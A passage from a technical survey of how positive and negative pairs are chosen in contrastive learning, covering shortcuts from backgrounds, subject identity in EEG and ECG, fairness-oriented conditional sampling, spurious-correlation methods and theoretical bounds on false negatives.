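The first version scored almost perfectly against other cells but much lower when the genes matched, which suggests that it relied partly on the gene list. It didn't rely on the list entirely, because its score with matched genes was still above the 0.2 expected from guessing. Training with shuffled negatives almost eliminated the difference between the two scores.

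Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the second version had trained on the kind of negative used in the test. Shuffling may also create a new shortcut. It can assign a low value to a gene that is highly active in almost every cell, and an encoder could learn to spot such unrealistic profiles without learning what distinguishes real cells from one another.

The short experiment didn't test whether the change helps with later tasks. The full system identified cell types more accurately than scGPT, an established model, with an average nearest-neighbour accuracy of 74.82% compared with scGPT's 70.99%. But the two systems also differ in several other ways, so this result doesn't show that the shuffled negatives helped.

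### Backgrounds in video

Methods for video usually take two clips from the same video as a positive pair and clips from other videos as negatives. The two clips tend to have the same background but not always the same movement. One clip from an athletics video might show running and another jumping, both on the same track.

In *Dual Contrastive Learning for Spatio-temporal Representation*, Ding, Qian and Xiong (2022) tested how much movement contributes by replacing the positive with a motionless clip made from a single repeated frame. They also tried the opposite, removing static content by subtracting each frame from the next. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recognised actions in UCF-101, which contains about 13,000 clips in 101 classes.

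| Positive for an ordinary clip | Action accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another clip from the same video | 48.9% |
| A single frame from that clip, repeated | 48.1% |
| The differences between its frames | 55.2% |
| Separate losses for the repeated frame and the differences | 60.2% |

Removing all movement from the positives lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so the ordinary method was learning little from movement. The background can help with recognising actions, since a basketball court is a good clue to basketball. This is probably why the motionless positives still did fairly well, and why combining both kinds of positive worked best.

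Taking negatives from the same video would make the background useless for identifying the positive, but it could do the same to the action. An action often lasts for the whole video, so if the anchor, positive and negatives all show someone rowing on the same river, neither the rowing nor the river distinguishes the positive from the negatives. Negatives from the same speech recording don't carry this risk, because a phone (a single speech sound) lasts only a fraction of a second.

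Ding and colleagues instead took positives from other videos. For each clip, they used the five clips with the most similar frame differences as positives for movement. In their full system, this raised accuracy from 64.3% to 67.1%, while matching clips by still frames raised it only to 64.5%. Using ten matches instead of five reduced the gain, probably because few of the clips they searched showed the same movement.

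*Motion-aware Contrastive Video Representation Learning via Foreground-background Merging* (2021) also changes the positives. Its method, FAME, pastes the moving part of a clip onto other backgrounds, so the positives share the movement but not the scene. Ding and colleagues compared their method with FAME on Diving-48, where the backgrounds are similar and the classes differ mainly in movement. After training on UCF-101 and then on labelled dives, their method scored 72.7% and FAME scored 67.8%. A network that started from random weights scored 50.7%.

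Changing the background doesn't remove every static clue, because the moving foreground also has features that stay constant, such as an actor's clothes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, built test videos whose static and moving parts matched different actions, and confirmed that models also rely on static features of the foreground. FAME would keep those features when it moved the actor to a new background.

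### People in brain and heart signals

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) differ between people because of anatomy and how well the electrodes make contact. In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals* (2020), Cheng, Goh and colleagues at Apple tested how these differences affect contrastive learning. They trained an encoder on recordings from 90 people who moved or imagined moving their hands or feet. Each positive pair was two augmented versions of the same stretch of signal.

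Besides ordinary negatives, they tried drawing all negatives from the same person as the anchor. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to identify the person while the encoder learns to make that network fail. The table shows linear probe accuracy on 16 other people. The movement probe was trained on data from the original 90 people for "new people", and on part of the 16 people's own data for "known people".

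| Training | Which of 16 people | Which of 4 movements, new people | Which of 4 movements, known people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 55.9% | 36.3% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary negatives | 88.6% | 49.4% | 46.6% |
| Same-person negatives | 68.4% | 49.9% | 46.4% |
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

Ordinary training made people much easier to identify. Same-person negatives undid more than half of that effect but hardly changed accuracy on movements, so identity information doesn't seem to have been displacing movement information. Adversarial training improved accuracy on known people by 3.7 points, even though it left more identity information than same-person negatives did. Reducing identity information therefore can't fully explain the gain.

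The results differed for heart recordings (ECG), where the task was to recognise abnormal beats and rhythms. Same-person negatives only slightly lowered the accuracy of identifying people, from 84.7% to 81.6%. Task accuracy, averaged over the classes, also fell from 66.3% to 65.1% for beats and from 49.4% to 46.0% for rhythms, but these drops were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

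Cheng and colleagues point out that abnormal beats are unevenly distributed between people, so recognising the person helps with recognising the beat. Weak adversarial training, which reduced identification of the person only to 82.9%, worked better than ordinary training, scoring 69.8% for beats and 52.3% for rhythms.

Large EEG models still have this problem. According to *DEFT* (2026), pretraining makes a person's identity much easier to extract than it is from raw EEG, but makes task labels only modestly easier to extract. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) likewise finds that differences between people account for more of the variation in the models' representations than the labels do. However, the models tested, CBraMod and LaBraM, learn by filling in hidden parts of recordings, not from positive and negative pairs, so contrastive pairs can strengthen identity information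 but are not its only cause.

A stretch of EEG can reveal the listening session it came from as well as the person's identity. *Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction via Two-Stage Training* (2026) deals with systems that use EEG to pick out the voice a listener is attending to. These systems can learn to recognise the session instead, which looks like success when the training and test data come from the same sessions. The remedy is to choose negatives so that signs of the session no longer help.

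A positive pair can also come from two different people. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CLISA that pairs recordings of two people watching the same part of an emotional video. By contrast, the survey notes that using recordings of the same person as positives pushes the model towards features specific to that person.

In some medical tasks, the aim is to learn about the source itself. *PACE-ECG* (2026) pairs different heart recordings of one patient taken within 60 days of each other, to capture what is stable about that patient. It uses at most 200 pairs per patient so that people who visit hospital often don't dominate the roughly 1.18 million pairs.

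*Patient-Aware Contrastive Learning Preserves Per-Patient Structure in RR-Interval Representations* (2026) uses the intervals between heartbeats to detect an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. Because what counts as normal varies between patients, two segments form a positive pair only if they come from the same patient and have the same rhythm. Negatives have a different rhythm and can come from any patient. Segments with the same rhythm from different patients are neither. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning would pull such segments together, which could erase each patient's own baseline.

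### Hidden causes in demonstrations

Positive pairs from the same source can share a cause that the data don't record, as well as attributes visible in the data. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) examines this problem in an agent that learns to reach a goal from demonstrations. The anchor is a situation plus an action, and the positive is a later situation from the same demonstration. The resulting score should measure how likely the action is to lead to the goal.

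In one of their tasks, a short route to the goal passes next to lava, and gusts of wind can push the agent in. The demonstrator can sense the wind and waits for it to drop, but the agent can't sense it. In the recorded demonstrations, stepping forward on the short route is therefore almost always followed by success. The contrastive score rates that step highly as a result, and the agent takes it regardless of the wind.

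Negatives from the same demonstration wouldn't correct this, because the positives themselves are misleading. They show what happened after the demonstrator chose to step forward, not what would happen if the agent did so in any wind. If $s$ is the situation, $a$ the agent's action and $a'$ the action that the demonstrator chose, the probability of ending up in $s'$ is

$$P_a(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a'}P(s'\text{ after }a\mid s,\,a')\,P(a'\mid s)$$

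The recordings reveal only the term in which $a'$ equals $a$. The other terms depend on what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently, for example by stepping forward at a moment when they waited.

Huang and colleagues fill in the missing terms with a deliberately pessimistic model. It matches the recorded outcomes when the two actions agree and favors bad outcomes when they differ. It also limits how much the outcome can change between similar actions. Their method, CauCRL, uses this model to simulate what would follow the agent's own actions and takes the positives from those simulations.

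| Task | Ordinary contrastive method | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| Maze with a swamp | 34.7% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot avoiding falling rocks | 62.9% | 81.5% |

These are the shares of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five training runs. The swamp result closely matches what the explanation predicts. The short route crosses three patches that each trap the agent 30% of the time, so an agent that ignores the danger should get through 34.3% of the time (0.7³). CauCRL always took the detour.

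The robot comparison is less even. The demonstrator never crossed when rocks were falling, so Huang and colleagues gave CauCRL's model extra recordings of forced crossings that ended in collisions. These may account for some of its advantage on that task. All three tasks also had a safe route that appeared in some demonstrations, which suits a method that assumes the worst about everything else.

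## Can an unwanted attribute be removed by choosing negatives that share it?

Taking negatives from the anchor's own recording is one form of conditional sampling, which draws negatives that share a chosen attribute with the anchor. The attribute can be anything recorded in the dataset, such as a person's gender or a text's subject area, or it can be predicted by a second model. Conditional sampling removes the reward for representing the attribute. In experiments, it usually makes the attribute harder to extract from the representation but doesn't erase it.

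### Conditional InfoNCE

Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning*, applied this idea to fairness. Two versions of one photo always show the same gender, while random negatives often show the other, so ordinary training rewards the encoder for representing gender. A classifier that uses those representations may then treat men and women differently. The remedy changes only what goes into a batch:

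1. Pick a value of the attribute, such as "female", as often as it occurs in the data.
2. Fill the batch with samples that have this value, and make two versions of each.
3. Compute InfoNCE as usual, with the other samples in the batch as negatives.

This loss has a full form, called C-InfoNCE, and a cheaper weak form. In the full form, the score that compares an anchor $x$ with a candidate $y$ also takes the attribute value $z$ as an input. As in the maze example, lowering the loss then raises a lower bound on $I(X;Y\mid Z)$, the information that the anchor adds to what the attribute reveals about the positive. The weak form keeps the ordinary score, which sees only $x$ and $y$. Its bound has a lower ceiling:

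$$E\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{E_z\big[p(x|z)\,p(y|z)\big]}\right]\le I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The two sides can differ a lot. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are coin tosses and $z$ records whether they match. Without $z$, $x$ gives no information about $y$, so the left side is zero. With $z$, $x$ determines $y$, so the right side is 1 bit. But if the anchor itself reveals the attribute, as a photo of a face often reveals gender, the two sides are equal because $x$ already gives the ordinary score the information in $z$.

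Ma and colleagues compared conditional sampling with SimCLR on several prediction tasks. The gap in the table is the sum of two differences between groups, in how often a classifier recognises true cases and in how often it wrongly flags other cases.

| Task (attribute) | Accuracy, SimCLR | Accuracy, conditional | Gap, SimCLR | Gap, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (gender) | 83.1% | 85.4% | 0.410 | 0.070 |
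| Reoffending (race) | 71.2% | 71.0% | 0.227 | 0.132 |
| Credit approval (age) | 72.5% | 74.3% | 0.382 | 0.128 |
| Law exam result (race) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 0.212 | 0.153 |
| Attractiveness in photos (gender) | 81.7% | 82.1% | 0.212 | 0.101 |
| Smiling in photos (gender) | 89.3% | 89.7% | 0.142 | 0.060 |

The gap shrank on every task, and accuracy barely fell. On the income task, though, a method that doesn't use contrastive pairs did better, with a gap of 0.030 and 84.0% accuracy.

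These gaps describe one classifier's predictions, which may be fair even if the representation still reveals gender. Ma and colleagues measured more directly how much information about an attribute remained, using speaker identity in speech. Conditional sampling lowered speaker identification accuracy from 93.4% to between 71% and 72% without lowering accuracy on speech sounds, so most of the speaker information remained.

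One likely reason is that other features predict the attribute, just as content can predict style. Even when every negative shows a woman, hair length and make-up help the encoder tell the photos apart, and a probe can infer gender from them.

### Rare and continuous values

Conditional sampling needs enough samples with the same attribute value, and these are hard to find when the value is rare or continuous, or when several attributes must match at once. For example, in one dataset of 11,788 bird photos, each photo is labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. In *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022) counted an average of 1.001 photos for each combination of attribute values, so almost no anchor would have even one matching negative.

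One solution is to group similar values, for example into ten-year age bands. Another is to use every sample in the batch but give more weight to those with values closer to the anchor's. If the weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, it is 1 for a sample of the anchor's own age, 0.61 for a difference of five years, 0.14 for ten and 0.0003 for twenty.

The kernel method of Tsai and colleagues computes its weights from a table $K$, which holds the similarity between the attribute values of every two samples in the batch. With $b$ samples in the batch, the loss for anchor $i$ is

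$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}+(b-1)\sum_{j=1}^{b} w_{ji}\,e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad w=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}K$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between anchor $i$ and the second version of sample $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity between the anchor and its positive. The constant $\lambda$ spreads the weight over samples with similar attribute values. The sum includes the positive, whose attribute value is identical to the anchor's, and if $\lambda$ were zero and $K$ invertible, the positive would receive all the weight. The loss would then be $\log b$ for any encoder, so the encoder would learn nothing.

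Someone still has to choose how similarity between attribute values translates into weight. Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, let the model learn this. They start from bell-curve weights and assume that the attribute values are vectors of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2-2z_i\cdot z_j$, so the weights become a softmax of $z_i\cdot z_j$. This is the same calculation as attention, the mechanism that Transformers use to decide which parts of their input to combine. Adding two learned matrices gives

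$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_j)/\rho\big)}{\sum_l\exp\big((W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_l)/\rho\big)}$$

where $\rho$ is a temperature. A sparse version first discards samples whose attribute values are very different from the anchor's.

Both papers tested their methods on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. The table shows the error of a linear probe that predicts the background colour, so a higher error means less colour information remains.

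| Training | Digit accuracy | Error in predicting colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 84.1% | 48.8 |
| Negatives from the same of ten colour groups | 85.9% | 64.9 |
| Kernel weights | 86.4% | 64.7 |
| Attention weights | 85.7% | 68.4 |
| Sparse attention weights | 86.4% | 74.0 |

The kernel method did no better than grouping the colours, apart from an accuracy difference within the variation between runs. It does avoid having to choose the number of groups, a choice that affected the results. Finer groups generally removed more colour information, but digit accuracy was highest with ten groups.

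If training adjusts the learned weights to lower the contrastive loss, it could favour negatives that are easy to tell from the anchor, including those with a different colour. The model could then use colour as a shortcut again. Discarding samples with very different colours limits this, which may be why the sparse version removed more colour information.

InfoCORE, a similar weighting method, addresses bias from laboratory batches. Drug researchers apply thousands of molecules to cells and record the effects as images or gene activity. They have to split this work into batches, and differences in equipment or cell cultures affect the data. In *Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) train encoders to match each molecule to its effects. If a batch tends to contain similar molecules, an encoder can narrow down the match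 by recognising the batch.

InfoCORE trains a classifier to estimate which batch a representation came from, then gives more weight to negatives that seem to come from the anchor's batch. Once the batch can no longer be predicted from the representations, the weights become equal and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE. Wang and colleagues report that the method improves prediction of molecular properties and matching of molecules to their effects.

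### Languages known mainly from the Bible

Conditional sampling did not beat ordinary negatives in a recent test on language identification. For many less common languages, Bible translations are the only available text, so a model may confuse features of the language with features of religious writing. In *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2,099 languages using both classification and supervised contrastive learning. In one version, each text's negatives were in a different language but shared its script and domain, such as the Bible or government documents.

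The test texts were translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 360 languages, a type of text absent from the models' training data. The score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of each language's texts that it identifies, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.8925 |
| With negatives from any other language | 0.9012 |
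| With negatives of the same script and domain | 0.8961 |

The standard deviation between runs was about 0.002, so the matched negatives gave at most a small improvement over classification alone. The paper's main reported gain, 3.2 percentage points for languages with little data, came from the version with ordinary negatives.

A shortage of matching negatives may be part of the explanation. Each anchor had access to 2,176 samples, and the rule required at least 1,024 negatives with the same script and domain. When there were too few, it dropped the domain requirement, then relaxed the script requirement. The negatives for many languages may therefore have been only loosely matched. Also, if all the text in a language comes from the Bible, its positives do too, and no choice of negatives can show the model how that language looks in other domains.

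### When the attribute helps with the task

As with augmentations, removing an attribute can hurt tasks that need it. Ma and colleagues warn that someone could remove gender from a model for medical diagnosis, where gender may be important.

Nielsen and Nguyen measured this loss of accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photos. The task was to predict whether people had labelled a face as attractive, and the attributes to remove were gender and whether the person was young. Both are strongly correlated with the attractiveness label. SimCLR was 77.7% accurate, with a fairness gap of 39.6 (lower is better). Sparse attention reduced the gap to 18.7 but lowered accuracy to 70.4%. Without the sparse step, accuracy was 73.7% and the gap was 23.5. Five versions of the kernel method were 69.9% to 71.1% accurate, with gaps of 20.8 to 22.4.

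Ma and colleagues found no such loss when they predicted the same label, but they conditioned only on gender. They also trained a two-layer network on the representations, whereas Nielsen and Nguyen used a linear classifier, so the extra attribute may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the lost accuracy may result from fairness itself. A model that can't use age or gender to predict a label correlated with both should make more mistakes, even if it keeps every other feature of the face.

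### Attributes that have to be guessed

Often nobody has recorded the unwanted attribute. Most photos of cows show grass, for example, and most photos of camels show sand, but the labels give only the animal. A classifier trained on these labels may rely on the background and fail on a cow in the desert.

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use this failure to guess the attribute. They first train an ordinary classifier and stop it from memorising the training data. If it relies on background, its prediction for a photo indicates what background the photo has. They then train a second model with supervised contrastive learning, using these predictions to choose the pairs:

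- Positives have the anchor's class but a different prediction, such as a cow on sand for a cow on grass.
- Negatives have a different class but the anchor's prediction, such as a camel on grass.

If the guesses are right, a photo with the same background is always a negative, and a photo with the same animal is always the positive. Giving photos similar representations because they share a background therefore raises the loss.

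A theorem in the paper explains why it helps to bring such positives together. Let $D$ be the largest average distance between the representations of two groups in the same class, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}}\le B\,C_1 D+C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(G/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the difference between the loss on the worst group in the class and the average loss. On the right, $G$ is the number of groups in the class and $n$ is the size of the smallest. The constants limit the classifier's weights ($B$), how steeply the loss can change ($C_1$) and how large it can get ($C_2$). Moving the groups closer together lowers the bound on the difference, but the bound is still loose if one group is very small.

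The next table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on a background that matches their type, water or land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. Group DRO uses the true group labels in training to reduce the loss on the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments |
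|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 62.6% (97.3%) | 47.7% (94.9%) | 58.6% (92.1%) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% (90.9%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 68.9% (81.7%) |
| Group DRO | 89.9% (92.0%) | 88.9% (93.9%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

Correct-N-Contrast came close to group DRO on the worst group without using the true groups in training, but it lost more average accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the sampling rules one at a time, which shows how much of the gain comes from the negatives.

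| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Same class, different prediction | Same prediction | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Same class, different prediction | Different class, same prediction | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Changing only the positives accounted for most of the improvement, about 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Matching the negatives as well added another 6 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. Together, both changes removed nearly all the estimated information about the background on Waterbirds, but on CelebA they reduced the information about gender by only about 55% compared with ordinary supervised contrastive learning.

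Other fairness methods also change the positives. *FairContrast* (2025) pairs people of the same class from different groups. *DualFair* (2023) fills each batch with people from one group. Each person's positive is a generated version of that person with, for example, the gender changed.

Wrong guesses can lower worst-group accuracy. On coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues started with the true colours and replaced some of them at random. Worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no replacements to 76.5% with 1% replaced and 61.3% with 10% replaced. Errors did less harm on photos. The first classifier guessed the background correctly for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender for 84.0% of CelebA images, and using the true attributes instead raised worst-group accuracy only to 90.1% and 89.2%, respectively.

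A classifier that fits its training data perfectly makes no mistakes on it, so its predictions no longer reveal the unwanted attribute. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) avoids this problem by grouping the classifier's internal representations into eight clusters. On CelebA, 97.3% of the photos matched the most common gender in their cluster, although the classifier was trained to predict only hair colour. The paper's method, PruSC, takes positives from the anchor's class but a different cluster, and negatives from the anchor's cluster regardless of class. It uses the contrastive loss to decide which half of the classifier's weights to keep, then trains the remaining network further on a small balanced set.

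PruSC scored 89.7% on the worst group in CelebA, similar to Correct-N-Contrast, but only 82.5% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues list higher scores for Correct-N-Contrast, but these match the scores Zhang and colleagues report for group DRO. The comparison on Waterbirds is uneven because PruSC uses no group labels, even to choose its settings. Le and colleagues point out that methods with access to the Waterbirds validation set benefit from its balanced backgrounds.

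PruSC's results depend on further training as well as on its contrastive pairs. On CelebA, the full method reached 89.6% worst-group accuracy. Accuracy was 43.7% without the further training, and 41.8% with the further training but without the contrastive loss.

With clusters, nobody has to decide which attribute is unwanted. In one set of skin photos, nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, while none of the malignant ones did. PruSC raised accuracy on malignant cases with patches, a group missing from the training data, from 34.4% to 75.1%. But it doesn't protect every group. Le and colleagues checked six attributes on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy rose for five but fell from 88.2% to 82.0% for the sixth, whether the person was young.

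### Negatives that keep only the texture

If no existing sample shares only the unwanted attribute with the anchor, it may be possible to make one. Image encoders often rely on texture, such as fur or grass, more than on shape. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) builds extra negatives from the anchor's own photo. These are either new images generated with the same texture or copies of the photo with small patches rearranged, so they keep the texture but lose the object. An encoder that relies on texture will confuse these negatives with the positive, so it has to learn shape as well.

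This made the representations more robust to changes in image style, but Ge and colleagues found that some ImageNet classes, especially closely related ones, are hard to recognise without texture.

A later version of the fairness paper by Ma and colleagues compares these negatives with conditional sampling, which uses same-gender negatives, on the CelebA attractiveness task. The fairness gap was 0.212 for SimCLR, 0.144 with the altered negatives and 0.101 with same-gender negatives, while accuracy was about 82% for all three. Reducing reliance on texture thus cut the gap by about a third without using gender labels. Ma and colleagues caution that making a model fairer for one attribute doesn't guarantee that it is fair for others.

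### Adding a penalty instead

Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, leave the sampler unchanged and add a penalty called FairKL to the loss. It compares the anchor's distances to two sets of positives, those that share the unwanted attribute and those that don't. If the distances in each set follow a bell curve, with averages $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, the penalty is

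$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu')^2}{\sigma'^2}-\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2}-1\right]$$

This is zero only if both the averages and the variances are equal. The method applies the same idea to the negatives.

FairKL's penalty can remove information that conditional sampling leaves in the representation. With conditional sampling, an encoder can keep gender in a separate part of the vector, where it cancels out of the contrastive loss. Under FairKL, that part would place positives that share the anchor's gender closer to the anchor than other positives, which raises the penalty.

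FairKL still requires the attribute to be labelled, and it needs both positives that share the anchor's attribute and positives that don't. In the coloured digits that Zhang and colleagues used, 99.5% of the samples in each class have the same colour, so a batch with 50 samples of one class would contain a sample in a different colour only about 22% of the time. Barbano and colleagues nevertheless report good results on heavily biased data. Equal averages and variances also don't guarantee that the attribute is gone, since a probe can use other differences.

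## How much harm do false negatives do, and can it be corrected without labels?

Random sampling sometimes picks false negatives, which are negatives that share the wanted attribute with the anchor. In a dataset with $C$ equally common classes, a random negative belongs to the anchor's class with probability $1/C$. With a batch of 512 photos, SimCLR gives each anchor 1,022 negatives, so about 102 of them would be false negatives on CIFAR-10 and about one on ImageNet.

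A larger batch doesn't change this share, but it makes false negatives harder to avoid. The chance that at least one of $k$ negatives shares the anchor's class is $1-(1-1/C)^k$, which is 34% for four negatives and ten classes, and 99.97% for 8,190 negatives and 1,000 classes. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) studies training without any false negatives, and its guarantee requires more labelled data as this probability rises. For InfoNCE, the share matters more than this probability, because each negative adds only one term to the sum.

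### Class collision

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, call it a class collision when a negative has the anchor's class. In their model, the anchor and its positive are two random samples of one class, and there is a single negative from the whole dataset. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$L=\tau^{+}L_{\text{same}}+(1-\tau^{+})L_{\text{different}}$$

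Here $\tau^{+}$ is the probability of a collision, which is $1/C$ for $C$ equally likely classes, and is unrelated to the temperature $\tau$. The loss is scaled to equal 1 when the positive and the negative get the same score. In a collision, both are random samples from the same class, so no encoder can distinguish the positive from the negative, and $L_{\text{same}}$ is at least 1.

The total loss therefore can't fall below $\tau^{+}$, or 0.1 with ten equal classes. This minimum is the same for every encoder, so it does no harm by itself. But $L_{\text{same}}$ can rise above 1 when an encoder gives very different representations to samples of one class. An encoder that separates dogs from cats perfectly but spreads the dogs widely can therefore have a higher loss than one that separates the two classes less well. Arora and colleagues also extended the analysis to many negatives and found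 that adding more beyond some threshold can hurt.

*Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) disputes that last point using the same model. If classes don't overlap, the optimal encoder still gives each class its own representation, shared by all its samples. If the classes are also equally common, adding negatives doesn't worsen the encoder's performance on later classification. This agrees with the density-ratio formula, in which sharing a class still raises a pair's score when some random negatives are false. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) finds that its results on optimal encoders hold, with small adjustments, whether or not collisions can happen.

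These arguments apply to positives drawn from the anchor's whole class. In practice, the positive is usually another version of the anchor's own photo, which changes what a collision does. If the anchor and a negative show different dogs, the encoder can tell the negative from the positive by the collar or the lawn, so the loss rewards it for representing those details and moving the two dogs apart. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting conflict, in which training pulls the representation of a dog's head towards that of the fur in the same photo but pushes it away from that of similar fur in another photo.

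Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, measured the harm from false negatives by using CIFAR-10 labels to draw negatives only from other classes. Linear probes did clearly better on these representations than on those learned with random negatives.

### Does the harm disappear with many classes?

If only one negative in a thousand is false, removing it should hardly matter. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They compare the usual loss, in which every other sample is a negative, with a loss that leaves out negatives of the anchor's class. For $C$ equal classes and a temperature of 1,

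$$0\le \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}\le \log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

Both losses are variants of InfoNCE that omit the positive from the denominator. The proof bounds how much the false negatives can add to that denominator. Cosine similarity lies between -1 and 1, so each false negative adds at most $e$ and each true negative at least $e^{-1}$. There are $C-1$ times as many true negatives as false ones, so the false negatives add at most $e^2/(C-1)$ times what the true ones do. The two losses therefore differ by at most $\log(1 + e^2/(C-1))$, which is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000.

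The theorem makes no assumptions about the encoder, the data or the augmentations. If the classes differ in size, the largest class determines the bound. Temperature is a more serious restriction, because the factor $e^2$ becomes $e^{2/\tau}$ at temperature $\tau$. With 1,000 classes and a temperature of 0.1, the bound is 13.1, which is too large to be useful. The real difference can grow too. In the earlier dog example, leaving out the second dog lowers this version of the loss by 0.55 at temperature 1 and by 6.6 at temperature 0.1.

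The bound also holds for every way of dividing the data into equal classes, including a random one, so it can't explain why an encoder groups dogs with other dogs and not with arbitrary photos.

In experiments, the difference between the two losses stayed within the bound and shrank as the number of classes grew. A model trained on the usual loss reached nearly as low a value of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ as a model trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ directly, but the same did not hold for accuracy. The table gives linear probe results from this study and from a follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025). The first study trained its probes on 100 labelled images per class.

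| Dataset (classes) | First study, all negatives | First study, true negatives | Follow-up, all negatives | Follow-up, true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 86.3% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 61.7% | 73.7% | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet (100) | 72.9% | 81.3% | 65.3% | 72.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | not tested | not tested | 44.6% | 45.8% |

In the first study, removing false negatives raised accuracy by 9.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 12.0 points on CIFAR-100, although the bound for CIFAR-100 is about eight times smaller. The gains in the follow-up also don't shrink steadily as the number of classes grows. Evidently, two losses can be close in value and still produce encoders of different quality.

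These gains are probably larger than a correction without labels could achieve, because leaving out negatives of the anchor's class gives the encoder information about which photos belong together. A second theorem in the first study shows how strong this signal is. If the encoder can be any function with at least $C-1$ output dimensions, the one that minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ maps each class to a single point. No positive pair joins two different dogs, but the loss no longer pushes them apart, and the best position for one dog relative to the other classes is the best position for all dogs.

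This is class collapse, as in supervised contrastive learning. Whether a negative is false also depends on the task. For example, two dogs of different breeds are a true negative pair if the task is to tell breeds apart.

The follow-up also compared the models' representations. It trained pairs of models from the same starting weights on the same batches, then scored how similarly they arranged the samples, with 1 meaning in the same way. After 1,000 passes through Tiny ImageNet, the model trained with false negatives scored 0.87 when compared with the model trained without them, and 0.043 when compared with a supervised contrastive model. Agreement rose with the number of classes, was higher at temperature 1 than at 0.1 or 0.5, and fell when training went on much longer. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee for this agreement can become uninformative after the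 first few passes in large-scale training.

Pushing dogs apart need not harm a classifier, as long as they don't move towards the cats. The first study measured this by taking the variance of a class along the line between two class centres and dividing it by the squared distance between them. Ordinary contrastive training reduced this ratio about tenfold but only modestly reduced the total spread within classes. The study proved that with many labelled examples, the variance along that line largely controls the error of a simple classifier. This helps explain why probes on ordinary contrastive models work fairly well even though training separates members of the same class.

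The results suggest that false negatives do the most harm when the later task has few classes or the data come from a narrow domain. In a large collection of chest X-rays, for example, each of several common findings appears in 10% to 25% of the reports. A low temperature can make the problem worse because it concentrates the repulsion on the nearest negatives, where false negatives are more common. That may be why they matter even on ImageNet, where only one random negative in a thousand is false. Huynh and colleagues found that removing two suspected false negatives from a set of 8,190 negatives changed accuracy by as much as one point.

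### Subtracting the expected false negatives

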